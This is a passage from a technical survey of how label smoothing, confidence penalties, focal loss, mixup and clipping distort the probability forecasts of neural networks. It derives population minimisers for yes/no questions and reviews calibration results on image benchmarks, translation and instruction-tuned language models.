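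Paleka and colleagues also show that noisy records can reward a forecaster for avoiding extreme probabilities. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each outcome is recorded wrongly with probability e. A forecaster who states the true probabilities has an expected log loss of 1/2 + e. Another forecaster clamps the same probabilities, raising any below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. The clamped forecasts have an expected loss of

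1/2 + e − t(1 + 2e) − log(1 − t)

The best threshold is t = 2e/(1 + 2e), and the improvement is 2e − log(1 + 2e), which is positive for every error rate between 0 and 1/2. With 5% errors, the best threshold is 9.1%, and clamping lowers the loss from 0.550 to 0.545. The threshold is higher than the error rate because clamping assigns the same probability to all the events below it, and on average 9.1% of those events are recorded as "yes".

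Stating the exact probability of a recorded "yes" would lower the loss to 0.543, so clamping achieves only about two-thirds of the possible gain. When forecasts are scored against the true outcomes instead, clamping at 9.1% raises the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.504.

Noisy training data are not in themselves a reason to use label smoothing. A strictly proper loss is lowest at the probability of the recorded label, including any recording errors, and *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) states this result for noisy labels. Plain cross-entropy therefore already teaches the model (1 − 2e)p + e, and smoothing shifts that probability again. With e = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.1% becomes 5.09% through the noise and 9.58% after smoothing. Together, the two shifts are equivalent to a single smoothing weight of 0.19. In the population, smoothing with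 α = 2e gives the right probability only if the training outcomes are clean and the outcomes to be forecast will be recorded with errors.

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) gives a formula that reduces the smoothing weight when labels are noisy, because noise already has a smoothing effect. If r* is the best weight for clean labels and e is the error rate, the best weight for noisy labels is (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e). For r* = 0.1, this is zero at an error rate of 5% and −0.125 at 10%. A negative weight moves the targets below 0 and above 1.

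To recover the true probability from noisy labels, r* must be zero, so the weight is always negative. The result is the corrected loss that *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) takes from earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues:

[(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Label smoothing adds a share of the loss on the opposite label, whereas this correction subtracts it. The correction requires a known error rate. With log loss, it is also dangerous for a network that can memorise its data, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the forecast for a recorded "yes" approaches 100%, leaving the training loss with no minimum.

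Smoothing can work better than loss correction when data are scarce. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, note that smoothing is equivalent to adding symmetric noise, but also relate it to loss correction. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) considers a network that memorises the few labels available for an input. If the only label is wrong, the corrected loss leads the network to memorise the mistake, while smoothing reduces this effect. When correct labels outnumber wrong ones, the corrected loss does better. These results concern classification errors and do not show that the smoothed probabilities are calibrated.

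### Changing the target

Several variants aim to keep the benefits of smoothing with less distortion. Liu and colleagues start from the penalty form. They prove that the divergence from the uniform distribution stays within log K of the average distance between the largest logit and the others. Label smoothing thus acts much like a constant pull towards equal logits, even on forecasts that are not extreme. Their margin-based version penalises only the part of each distance above a margin m:

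cross-entropy + λ Σ_k max(0, max_j z_j − z_k − m)

The margin-based loss was tested with a penalty weight λ of 0.1 and a margin m of 6 or 10 between logits, depending on the dataset. For a yes/no question, a margin of 6 corresponds to a probability of 99.75%, and a margin of 10 to 99.995%. Within those limits the penalty is zero, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true probability is more extreme, the penalty for going past the limit outweighs the small gain in expected log loss, so the best forecast stays at the limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the same 50-layer ResNet, the margin-based loss had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.64%, compared with 3.17% for label smoothing.

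Park, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *ACLS*, calculate the gradients of several calibration losses and show that each resembles label smoothing with a different rule for adjusting the targets. They criticize the margin-based loss for leaving the target of the model's top answer unchanged. Their adaptive loss lowers that target and raises the others, by amounts that grow with the excess over the margin. It had an ECE of 1.05% in the same Tiny-ImageNet comparison. Like the margin-based loss, it is inactive inside the margin, so it removes the bias there. With their settings, it keeps yes/no forecasts that would otherwise fall outside the margin very close to it.

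Liu and JaJa (2020), in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, keep the fixed weight α but distribute it unevenly, giving more to classes similar to the correct one. For a photograph of a dolphin, they assign more probability to "seal" than to "rose". Of the similarity measures they tried, the most successful was the distance between numerical representations of the class names. With a 34-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, this version reduced top-class ECE to 1.23%, from 5.24% with uniform smoothing.

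The similarity-based target still biases forecasts, but towards plausible answers. It has no advantage on a yes/no question, because there is only one other answer. Liu and JaJa assign all of α to the incorrect answers, so when α = 0.1 the target for a "yes" is 0.9, compared with 0.95 under uniform smoothing. The population minimiser is (1 − 2α)p + α, the same as for uniform smoothing with twice the weight.

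Lienen and Hüllermeier's label relaxation replaces the single target distribution with a set of distributions. Any forecast that gives the observed answer a probability of at least 1 − α has zero loss. The loss compares any other forecast with the nearest distribution in the set. The method allows forecasts near 100% without pushing the network towards them, and they present it as a way to reduce the bias of smoothing. On CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer ResNet, they measured an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 5.3% for label smoothing, after tuning both for low ECE. With DenseNet, label relaxation was slightly worse.

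For uncertain yes/no events, label relaxation doesn't remove the bias. When the forecast q lies between α and 1 − α, the expected loss is, apart from a constant,

−[α + (1 − 2α)p] log q − [1 − α − (1 − 2α)p] log(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest at q = α + (1 − 2α)p, as with similarity-based smoothing. Moving q above 1 − α makes the loss zero when the event happens but increases it when the event does not. The forecaster can predict with certainty without increasing the expected loss only if p is exactly 0 or 1. Most photographs have a nearly certain label, so image benchmarks provide little evidence of how the method would treat a 90% forecast of an election.

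The population minimisers for yes/no questions compare as follows:

| Training target | True probability 0.1% | True probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing, α = 0.1 | 5.09% | 86% |
| Class-similarity smoothing, α = 0.1 | 10.08% | 82% |
| Label relaxation, α = 0.1 | 10.08% | 82% |
| Margin-based or adaptive, margin 6 | 0.25% | 90% |
| Margin-based or adaptive, margin 10 | 0.1% | 90% |

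Only the two losses with a margin remove the bias over most of the range. The margin has to be at least 6.9 to allow a forecast of 0.1%, and at least 13.8 to allow a forecast of one in a million. But a margin that wide also lets an overfitted network give 99.9% to events that happen 80% of the time.

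## Confidence penalties, focal loss and related changes to the loss

Label smoothing discourages extreme forecasts by changing the training targets. Other methods change the loss, blend training examples or limit the model's outputs. As with label smoothing, we can analyze each method by finding the forecast q that has the lowest expected loss when an event has true probability p.

### The confidence penalty

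The entropy of a forecast, H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k, measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible answers. For a yes/no question the entropy is 0 at 0% and 100%, and it peaks at log 2, or 0.693, at 50%. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the entropy from the log loss:

log loss − β H(q)

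Researchers in reinforcement learning had already used an entropy bonus to stop an agent from settling on one course of action too early. In supervised learning, the bonus penalizes confident forecasts.

For a yes/no question, the derivative of the expected log loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), and the derivative of −βH(q) is β logit(q), where logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). The best forecast makes the sum of the two zero. Multiplying through by q(1 − q) gives

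p = q + β q(1 − q) logit(q)

The expected loss is strictly convex in q, so no other forecast has as low an expected loss. When q is above 50%, its logit is positive, so q is lower than p. With β = 0.1, an event with a true probability of 90% gets a forecast of 87.9%, and with β = 1 it gets 71%.

There is also a ceiling. Putting p = 1 and dividing by 1 − q leaves

β q logit(q) = 1

which has the solution 78.2% for β = 1 and 99.995% for β = 0.1. The ceiling exists because the two slopes behave differently near certainty. For an event that always happens, the slope of the log loss approaches −1 as q approaches 1, while the slope of the penalty grows without limit, so the penalty must win in the end. With β = 0.1 it barely wins. A forecast of 99.995% has a lower loss than one of 100% by about 0.000005, which is too little to matter in training.

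Pereyra and colleagues relate the confidence penalty to label smoothing, whose penalty is D(u‖q), where u is the uniform distribution and q is the forecast. This penalty is infinite for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Swapping u and q gives D(q‖u) = log K − H(q), which never exceeds log K and differs from the confidence penalty only by a constant. With β = 0.1, the penalty on a yes/no question is therefore only 0.069 higher for a forecast of 100% than for a forecast of 50%.

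The difference between label smoothing and the confidence penalty matters most for rare events. At a true probability of 90%, label smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers the forecast by four percentage points, and the confidence penalty with β = 0.1 lowers it by two. At a true probability of 0.1%, smoothing raises the forecast to 5.09% and the penalty raises it to 0.25%. For a one-in-100,000 event, smoothing gives a forecast of 5% and the penalty gives 0.011%, about eleven times the true probability.

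With more possible answers the ceiling drops. For K answers the condition becomes

β q log((K − 1) q / (1 − q)) = 1

and with ten answers and β = 1 the solution is 48%. That was the value of β that worked best for Pereyra and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where their network misclassified only 1.17% of the test images. A network that reached the population minimiser would never give a digit more than 48%, while being right about 99% of the time. On the photographs of CIFAR-10 the best β was 0.1, for which the ceiling is 99.96%. In machine translation it was 2.5. A developer who picks β for accuracy may thus end up with almost any distortion of the probabilities.

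Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version that penalises a forecast only when its entropy falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a yes/no forecast of about 95%. Less confident forecasts are not penalised, so an event with a true probability of 90% still gets a forecast of 90%. With β = 0.1, true probabilities between 95% and about 96.4% all get a forecast of 95%. Above that, forecasts follow the same curve as without the threshold, up to the same ceiling. In early experiments, models trained faster with this version, but Pereyra and colleagues mostly used the simpler one because it has one fewer setting.

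### Focal loss

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where examples of one class vastly outnumber the rest. It multiplies the log loss by a power of the probability that the model gave to wrong answers:

−(1 − q_y)^γ log q_y

Here q_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and setting γ = 0 gives the log loss. With γ = 2, an example's loss is 1% of its log loss when q_y is 90%, and 81% when q_y is 10%. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the model gets wrong.

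Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the forecast that minimises the expected focal loss ranks the most probable class first for every value of γ. Focal loss is therefore a sound choice for anyone who only wants the right class. But they also proved that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0.

For a yes/no question the expected loss is

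−p (1 − q)^γ log q − (1 − p) q^γ log(1 − q)

Differentiating it produces one function twice, once at q and once at 1 − q:

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ v (1 − v)^(γ−1) log v

The derivative of the expected loss is −p φ(q)/q + (1 − p) φ(1 − q)/(1 − q). Setting it to zero and solving for p gives

p = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)), with h(v) = v / φ(v)

Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived this recovery formula for any number of answers. The true probability of answer k is h(q_k) divided by the sum of h over all answers.

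Suppose a model trained with γ = 3 gives one of two answers a probability of 80%. Then φ(0.8) = 0.008 + 0.0214 = 0.0294, so h(0.8) = 27.2. For the other answer, φ(0.2) = 0.512 + 0.618 = 1.130, so h(0.2) = 0.177. If the network has reached the population minimiser, the true probability of the first answer is 27.2 / 27.377, or 99.35%.

Focal loss sets no ceiling in spite of this. As q approaches 1, φ(q) approaches 0 and h(q) grows without limit, so a certain event still gets 100%. The forecasts get there very slowly, though:

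| True probability | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 0.25% | 21.9% | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 86% | 87.9% | 71% | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 98.3% | 77.5% | 92.7% | 78.0% |
| 100% | 95% | 99.995% | 78.2% | 100% | 100% |

Focal loss can distort forecasts of rare events more than label smoothing does, even though it puts no ceiling on confidence. With γ = 3, it forecasts 13% for an event whose true probability is 0.1%, which is 130 times too high. Label smoothing with a floor of 5% would forecast about 5%. However, focal loss distinguishes better between rare events. It forecasts 4.2% for a one-in-100,000 event, whereas label smoothing would again forecast about 5%.

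A trained network can come close to these numbers. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, trained a small network with γ = 1 to say whether an MNIST digit was a 1. They gave it only two coarse features of each image, which compared the brightness of the upper and lower halves and of the left and right halves. The 60,000 images therefore had only 16 possible inputs, and the frequency of 1s for each input could be measured directly from the data. The network's outputs were within 0.017 of the focal minimiser calculated from those frequencies. This is close to the ideal case, because with so few inputs the network could memorise almost nothing.

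### Questions with many answers

On a yes/no question, the focal minimiser is underconfident except at 50% and at certainty. With more than two possible answers, Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that it is underconfident whenever the top output lies between 50% and 100%, but it can be overconfident when the top output is low. They found examples of overconfidence with as few as five answers, though only for γ of 0.03 or less. Overconfidence is easier to produce with hundreds of answers.

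The effect of focal loss depends heavily on the form of the question, as the papal election shows. Suppose one of 100 cardinals has a 10% chance and the other 99 share the remaining 90% equally. With γ = 1, a model that chooses among all 100 gives the favourite 10.9%, which is slightly too high. A model trained with the same loss gives him 22.6% when the question is only whether he will become pope.

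Shah and colleagues prove that the minimiser is unique and describe how it lowers large probabilities, raises those in the middle and can also lower very small ones. For example, in a race between seven evenly matched candidates and an outsider with a 0.1% chance, the outsider's forecast falls to 0.089% when γ = 1. On a yes/no question, the minimiser never lowers very small probabilities, and a true 0.1% rises to 2.3%. They conjecture that it never lowers them with three answers either, after extensive simulations found no counterexample. With four or more answers, they have examples where it does, but for any fixed number of answers this stops once γ is large enough.

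Developers use focal loss on unbalanced data, such as data with few positive cases, to shift probability towards the less likely answers. It usually does this, but the very rarest answers may lose some probability.

### Is focal loss an entropy bonus?

A common explanation holds that focal loss is cross-entropy plus a reward for entropy. It goes back to Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, who proved for γ of at least 1 that

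focal loss ≥ D(target‖q) − γ H(q)

Vasilev and D'yakonov repeat the inequality and conclude that optimising focal loss increases the entropy of the forecasts. Liu and colleagues describe both label smoothing and focal loss as implicitly maximising entropy.

With γ = 3, the right-hand side is a confidence penalty with β = 3, but it is far from equal to focal loss. For an event that is certain to happen, the right-hand side is lowest at a forecast of 63%, where it is −1.51 and focal loss is 0.02. Focal loss is lowest at 100%. Lowering the larger of two quantities does not necessarily lower the smaller one, so we cannot tell from the inequality alone which forecast minimises focal loss.

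Most of the looseness in the proof's bound comes from two steps. First, the proof replaces (1 − q)^γ with 1 − γq, which is never larger but can be much smaller. At q = 0.63 and γ = 3, for example, it replaces 0.05 with −0.89. Second, the resulting bound for a recorded outcome contains only the correct answer's share of the entropy, but the proof then includes the shares of all the other answers, which lowers the bound further. Mukhoti and colleagues note that with ordinary labels only the correct answer's share matters.

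Their conclusion about entropy still holds in most cases. Shah and colleagues prove that the distribution minimising focal loss has at least as much entropy as the true distribution, provided that it does not shrink the smallest probabilities. This condition holds for every yes/no question. The entropy explanation is wrong about the shape of the distortion, including the ceiling, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that it cannot account for overconfidence on questions with many possible answers.

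Park and colleagues instead approximate a version of focal loss, in which γ depends on the example, as a form of label smoothing. The same caution applies to this comparison, because label smoothing puts a ceiling on confidence for every question and focal loss does not.

### A proper loss with a missing last step

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) replaces the inequality with an exact result by proving that focal loss equals a proper loss applied to a transformed forecast. The transformation is the recovery formula, which makes every yes/no forecast more confident except 0%, 50% and 100%. For γ = 3, it changes 80% to 99.35%, which the proper loss then scores.

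Training with focal loss therefore gives the same gradients as adding a fixed, confidence-raising layer to the end of the network and training the whole with a proper loss. The difference arises when someone uses the model, because people usually read the probability before that last layer. Komisarenko and Kull give the example of 100 training cases with identical features, 80 of them positive. A proper loss trains the model to predict 80%, while focal loss with γ = 2 trains it to predict about 63%, which the added layer would raise to 80%.

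*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) studies losses of this kind, which combine a proper loss with an invertible link function. It shows that such a loss puts cases on the correct side of every probability threshold if and only if the proper loss inside it is strictly proper. The threshold has to go through the same transformation. For example, an insurer who wants to act when an event is at least 90% likely should act at an output of 64.7% if the model was trained with focal loss at γ = 3. *Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) identifies several improper losses, proves that each has an invertible map back to the true probabilities, and gives a general condition under which such a map exists.

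On yes/no questions, the confidence-raising layer is almost exactly temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. Komisarenko and Kull prove that it lies between temperature scaling with T = 1/(γ + 1) and with T = 1/(γ + 1 − ½ log(γ + 1)), which are 0.25 and 0.30 for γ = 3. The best single temperature for γ = 3 is about 0.28. When they fitted a temperature for each γ, temperature scaling reproduced the layer's output to within 0.1 percentage points. Focal loss with γ = 3 therefore trains a model to output the true probabilities flattened by a temperature of about 3.6. With three or four possible answers, the approximation is worse, with differences of up to eight percentage points for large γ.

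The link to temperature suggests a way to predict how a real network will behave. Komisarenko and Kull assume that overfitting makes a network overconfident by a similar factor whatever the loss, so the temperatures multiply. Figures from Mukhoti and colleagues let us check this on a yes/no task, classifying film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. Their network trained with cross-entropy was overconfident and needed a temperature of 1.8. Multiplying by 0.28 gives 0.5, which matches the best temperature for the network trained with γ = 3. The agreement may be luck, since this is one dataset and they searched temperatures in steps of 0.1. But focal loss clearly overcorrected and left the network underconfident, with a top-class ECE before any rescaling of 16.05%, compared with 7.37% for cross-entropy.

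Whether the recovery formula helps also depends on overfitting. Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested it on artificial data with three classes and known probabilities, where it brought the forecasts almost exactly onto the true curves, while temperature scaling left a visible gap. On photographs of house numbers, with a 110-layer ResNet, the formula substantially lowered ECE. On CIFAR-10 it raised ECE, and it did more harm with larger networks or with a tenth of the training data. A network that has memorised its training examples is already more confident than the focal minimiser, so the formula, like the inversion of label smoothing, sharpens forecasts that are already sharp enough.

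### Penalties on logits, mixup and clipping

Some methods penalise the size of the logits instead of the probabilities. The simplest version for a yes/no question adds λz² to the loss, where z is the logit. The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to the logit is q − p, and the penalty contributes 2λz, so the best forecast satisfies

p = q + 2λ logit(q)

With λ = 0.01, the logit penalty caps forecasts at 94.4%. A true probability of 90% becomes a forecast of 86.3%, and a true probability of 0.1% becomes 5.7%. These values are close to those for label smoothing with α = 0.1. The confidence penalty has the same formula with β q(1 − q) in place of 2λ. That factor shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1, so a modest confidence penalty, unlike the logit penalty, barely changes forecasts for rare events.

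*Cut your losses with squentropy* describes a related loss, squentropy, which keeps the logits of the wrong answers near zero while the logit of the correct answer rises. The probability of the correct answer may then approach 1 more slowly than under cross-entropy, leaving fewer forecasts near certainty when training stops.

Mixup changes the inputs as well as the targets. It draws two training examples and a random weight w between 0 and 1, and trains the model on the blended input w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂ with the blended target w y₁ + (1 − w) y₂. Because words can't be averaged the way pixel values can, a developer using mixup on written forecasting questions would have to blend the network's internal numerical representations of them.

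The loss on the blended data is still a proper one, but the blended data are not the cases that the model will face. What it learns to say about an ordinary input depends on how it generalises from the blends, so mixup has no fixed formula for the population minimiser. A crude model gives some idea of the effect. Suppose w is uniform between 0 and 1 and the network notices only the input with the larger weight. That weight averages 0.75, so the network learns

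q = 0.75 p + 0.25 b

where b is the base rate of "yes" in the training data. This is label smoothing towards the base rate instead of towards 50%. If 10% of past questions resolved yes, a true 90% becomes 70% and a true 0.1% becomes 2.6%. A real network sees more of both inputs than this, and its forecasts may shift less.

Hard clipping, which Paleka and colleagues applied to noisy records, keeps every forecast between ε and 1 − ε. This limits the loss from a single mistake. With limits of 1% and 99%, no forecast can have a log loss above 4.61, while an unclipped forecast of 0.001% for an event that happens has a log loss of 11.5. But clipping also raises forecasts for rarer events to 1%. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, this increases the expected log loss from 0.008 to 0.015.

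Clipping can be applied after training or inside the training loss. Clipping after training leaves the network unchanged, and anyone with the original outputs can undo it. Clipping inside the loss makes the gradient zero once a forecast passes a limit, so the loss stops pushing the forecast further. If the upper limit is 99% and an event has a true probability of 99.9%, all forecasts from 99% to 100% have the same expected loss. The true probability still minimises the expected loss, but so do other forecasts, so the clipped loss is proper but not strictly proper. Clipping has no effect between the limits, so it doesn't correct a network that gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time.

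The table below compares the methods, including the margin-based loss from the discussion of label smoothing, on yes/no questions. The last column assumes the network has reached the population minimiser.

| Method | Strictly proper? | Ceiling | Way back to the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Yes | None | Not needed |
| Label smoothing | No | 1 − α/2 | p = (q − α/2) / (1 − α) |
| Margin-based smoothing | No | The probability at logit m | None needed inside the margin, none possible at its edge |
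| Confidence penalty | No | Solves β q logit(q) = 1 | p = q + β q(1 − q) logit(q) |
| Focal loss | No | None | p = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)) |
| Squared-logit penalty | No | Solves 2λ logit(q) = 1 − q | p = q + 2λ logit(q) |
| Mixup | No, for unblended cases | Depends on the network and the data | No general formula |
| Hard clipping | No, only proper | 1 − ε | None needed between the limits, none possible at them |

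## Why these methods often reduce calibration error in practice

Overfitting makes a network overconfident, while the population minimisers of label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss are underconfident on yes/no questions, so the two errors can offset each other. If overfitting raises a network's average confidence eight percentage points above its accuracy, a regulariser that lowers average confidence by six points leaves the network two points overconfident on average, and one that lowers it by twelve leaves it four points underconfident. But overfitting and the regulariser may affect different questions, so the network can still have large errors on particular questions when its average confidence equals its accuracy.

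### An average that hides two errors

Suppose half of a regularised classifier's cases are easy and half are hard. Its top answer is right 99% of the time on the easy cases and 70% on the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 84.5%. If it assigns its top answer a probability of 87% on the easy cases and 82% on the hard ones, its average confidence is also 84.5%, but it is 12 percentage points underconfident on the easy cases and 12 points overconfident on the hard ones.

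| Network | Easy cases | Hard cases | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 99.9% | 95% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.502 |
| Regularised | 87% | 82% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.406 |
| Perfect | 99% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

With ten bins, the 82% and 87% predictions fall in the same bin, so their errors cancel. With fifteen, a boundary at 86.7% separates them, and the expected calibration error is almost as large as the overfitted network's. Log loss, calculated here for the yes/no question of whether the top answer is right, doesn't depend on bins. By this measure, the network has improved but is still well short of perfect. A trader who relied on the 82% figure and paid 80 cents for contracts that pay a dollar when a hard answer is right would lose ten cents per contract on average.

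In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) analysed the gradients of label smoothing and found that it suppresses the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. Label smoothing therefore tends to make confidence more similar across easy and hard cases.

ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, point out that it equals that gap when a network is overconfident in every bin:

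ECE = average confidence − accuracy

If accuracy is no higher than confidence in any bin, lowering confidence without changing accuracy lowers ECE by the average reduction in confidence, regardless of which forecasts become less confident, until some bin becomes underconfident. This condition often nearly holds. When forecasts were divided into 100 bins, accuracy was no higher than confidence in 95 of them on CIFAR-100 and in 80 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), which studies language models trained on their own answers, warns that every remedy it tested would look like an improvement if judged by raw calibration error, including some that left the model badly underconfident.

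### Label smoothing on photographs and translations

Much of label smoothing's reputation for improving calibration goes back to Müller and colleagues. They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a network called Inception-v4 on ImageNet, and a Transformer to translate English into German. For the translations, they measured the model's confidence in the next token, given a correct beginning of the sentence. They compared label smoothing with ordinary training, and with temperature scaling applied to the ordinary network:

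| Task | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) | 0.021 (T = 1.9) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) | 0.022 (T = 1.4) |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) | 0.018 (T = 1.13) |

Smoothing removed 84% of the measured error on CIFAR-100 and about half of it on ImageNet, where they had not tuned α extensively.

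In translation, smoothing made the log loss worse even though it lowered ECE. Müller and colleagues varied the temperature of networks trained with and without smoothing, and the one without it had the better log loss at every temperature. They also cite earlier results for the Transformer, in which smoothing raised perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, from 4.67 to 4.92, an increase of about 0.05 in log loss per token. The translations improved slightly, from 25.3 to 25.8 on BLEU, a standard score of translation quality.

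Part of the increase in log loss may come directly from the smoothed targets. When the next token is certain, smoothing with α = 0.1 trains the model to give it a probability of about 90%, which results in a log loss of 0.105 instead of zero. Underconfidence on such tokens can offset overconfidence on less predictable ones in the ECE, but both increase log loss.

Smoothing helps less, or does harm, when a network is not very overconfident without it. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet whose ECE was only 3.37% without regularisation. Label smoothing raised it to 5.86% and focal loss to 8.21%, while the confidence penalty and mixup lowered it to about 2%. They suspect that the network had overfitted too little for the stronger corrections to help. The network classified about 78% of its ImageNet training examples correctly, compared with more than 99% for their networks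 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

When the same trained networks were tested on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same process, the accuracy of the unregularised network fell from 76% to 63% and its ECE rose to 8.12%. The network trained with label smoothing had an ECE of 3.57%, and the one trained with focal loss had 4.80%. Both were better calibrated than the unregularised network, although they had been worse calibrated on the original test set. This is probably because the reduction in their confidence, which was too large for the original photographs, offset the greater overconfidence that came with harder ones.

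Singh and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the ECE of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, from 4.80% to 3.86%. It also lowered the AUROC from 91% to 76%, which made the network's confidence much less useful for identifying its mistakes.

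### Mixup and overshooting

Overconfidence builds up during training. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found that VGG-16 began underconfident on CIFAR-100, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off. With mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, confidence stayed much closer to accuracy. In a longer experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ECE of mixup networks showed no upward trend even after 1,000 passes through the data. Because the blending is random, a network rarely trains on the same input twice, so it has little chance to memorise.

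The softened labels were essential to this benefit, and the extra variety of inputs was not enough by itself. When Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images as before but gave each blend the full label of the image with the larger weight, the calibration benefit disappeared. They also found that blending with softened labels helped on three text datasets.

Mixup has a parameter a that controls the distribution of the blending weight and therefore how much the labels are softened. At a = 0.4, the larger of the two weights averages 84%, and at a = 1 it averages 75%. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered ECE from 0.023 to 0.019 at a = 0.4 but raised it to 0.100 at a = 1. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.049 to 0.035 at a = 0.5 and rose to 0.091 at a = 1. Label smoothing with a weight of 0.1 also raised the ECE of these networks, to 0.089 on CIFAR-10 and 0.066 on CIFAR-100.

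Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the higher errors under strong mixup to underconfidence. They also measured overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. As the mixup parameter a increased, overconfidence error fell steadily, but ECE fell at first and then rose, as one would expect if the correction first offset the overconfidence and then exceeded it.

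Combining two methods that each reduce calibration error can increase it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was 3.60% with cross-entropy, 2.86% with mixup and 1.22% with focal loss at γ = 2, but 27.92% with mixup and focal loss combined. Accuracy was within about a point of 93% in all four cases, so if the combined network was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 65%.

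The results changed when the training data was an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Cross-entropy now gave an ECE of 20.20%, so there was far more overconfidence to offset. The combination lowered the ECE to 11.48%, but mixup alone, in a stronger form than before, lowered it to 1.72%.

Gao and colleagues also trained networks to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, a yes/no task in which, as in many forecasting problems, positives are relatively rare. Of the 5,344 patients in their main dataset, 606 had cancer. The network trained with cross-entropy had an ECE of 1.72%. Focal loss raised it to 16.16%, while slightly improving accuracy. An increase this large is unsurprising, because when the true risk is 9.4%, the forecast that minimises expected focal loss with γ = 2 is 30%. On patients from two other sources, where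 cross-entropy had an ECE of 10% to 13%, focal loss slightly raised the ECE in one group and lowered it in the other.

### Language models after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of instructions and good responses, usually with cross-entropy on each token of the response. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared several open models before and after this stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident. They then tuned three models themselves on each of three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at α = 0.1. The ECE on MMLU fell in every case:

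| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. ECE also fell on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

The smoothed targets alone do not explain these gains. Gemma2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1 each wrong token receives a target of 0.00004%. If an evaluator rescales the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to one, the population minimiser becomes almost unbiased, and a true probability of 1% stays at 1.0000%. Even on a memorised question, the smoothed targets would allow more than 99.99% for the right letter after rescaling. Smoothing must therefore have lowered confidence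 by changing how the network generalised.

Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing encourages a model to form more diverse internal representations, which may be one reason it reduces calibration error. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning makes these representations less diverse, and a theoretical bound links low diversity to worse calibration on unfamiliar data.

Smoothing can also fail. In tests on Llama3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all tuned on the same data, smoothing clearly improved the largest model but helped the 3-billion model much less and the smallest least of all. A possible explanation is that model size and vocabulary limit confidence. A language model computes its logits from a list of D internal numbers, and if those numbers and the weights of the last layer are bounded, the logits can't grow faster than √D. A larger vocabulary also makes it harder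 to concentrate probability on one token. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore never become overconfident enough for smoothing to help.

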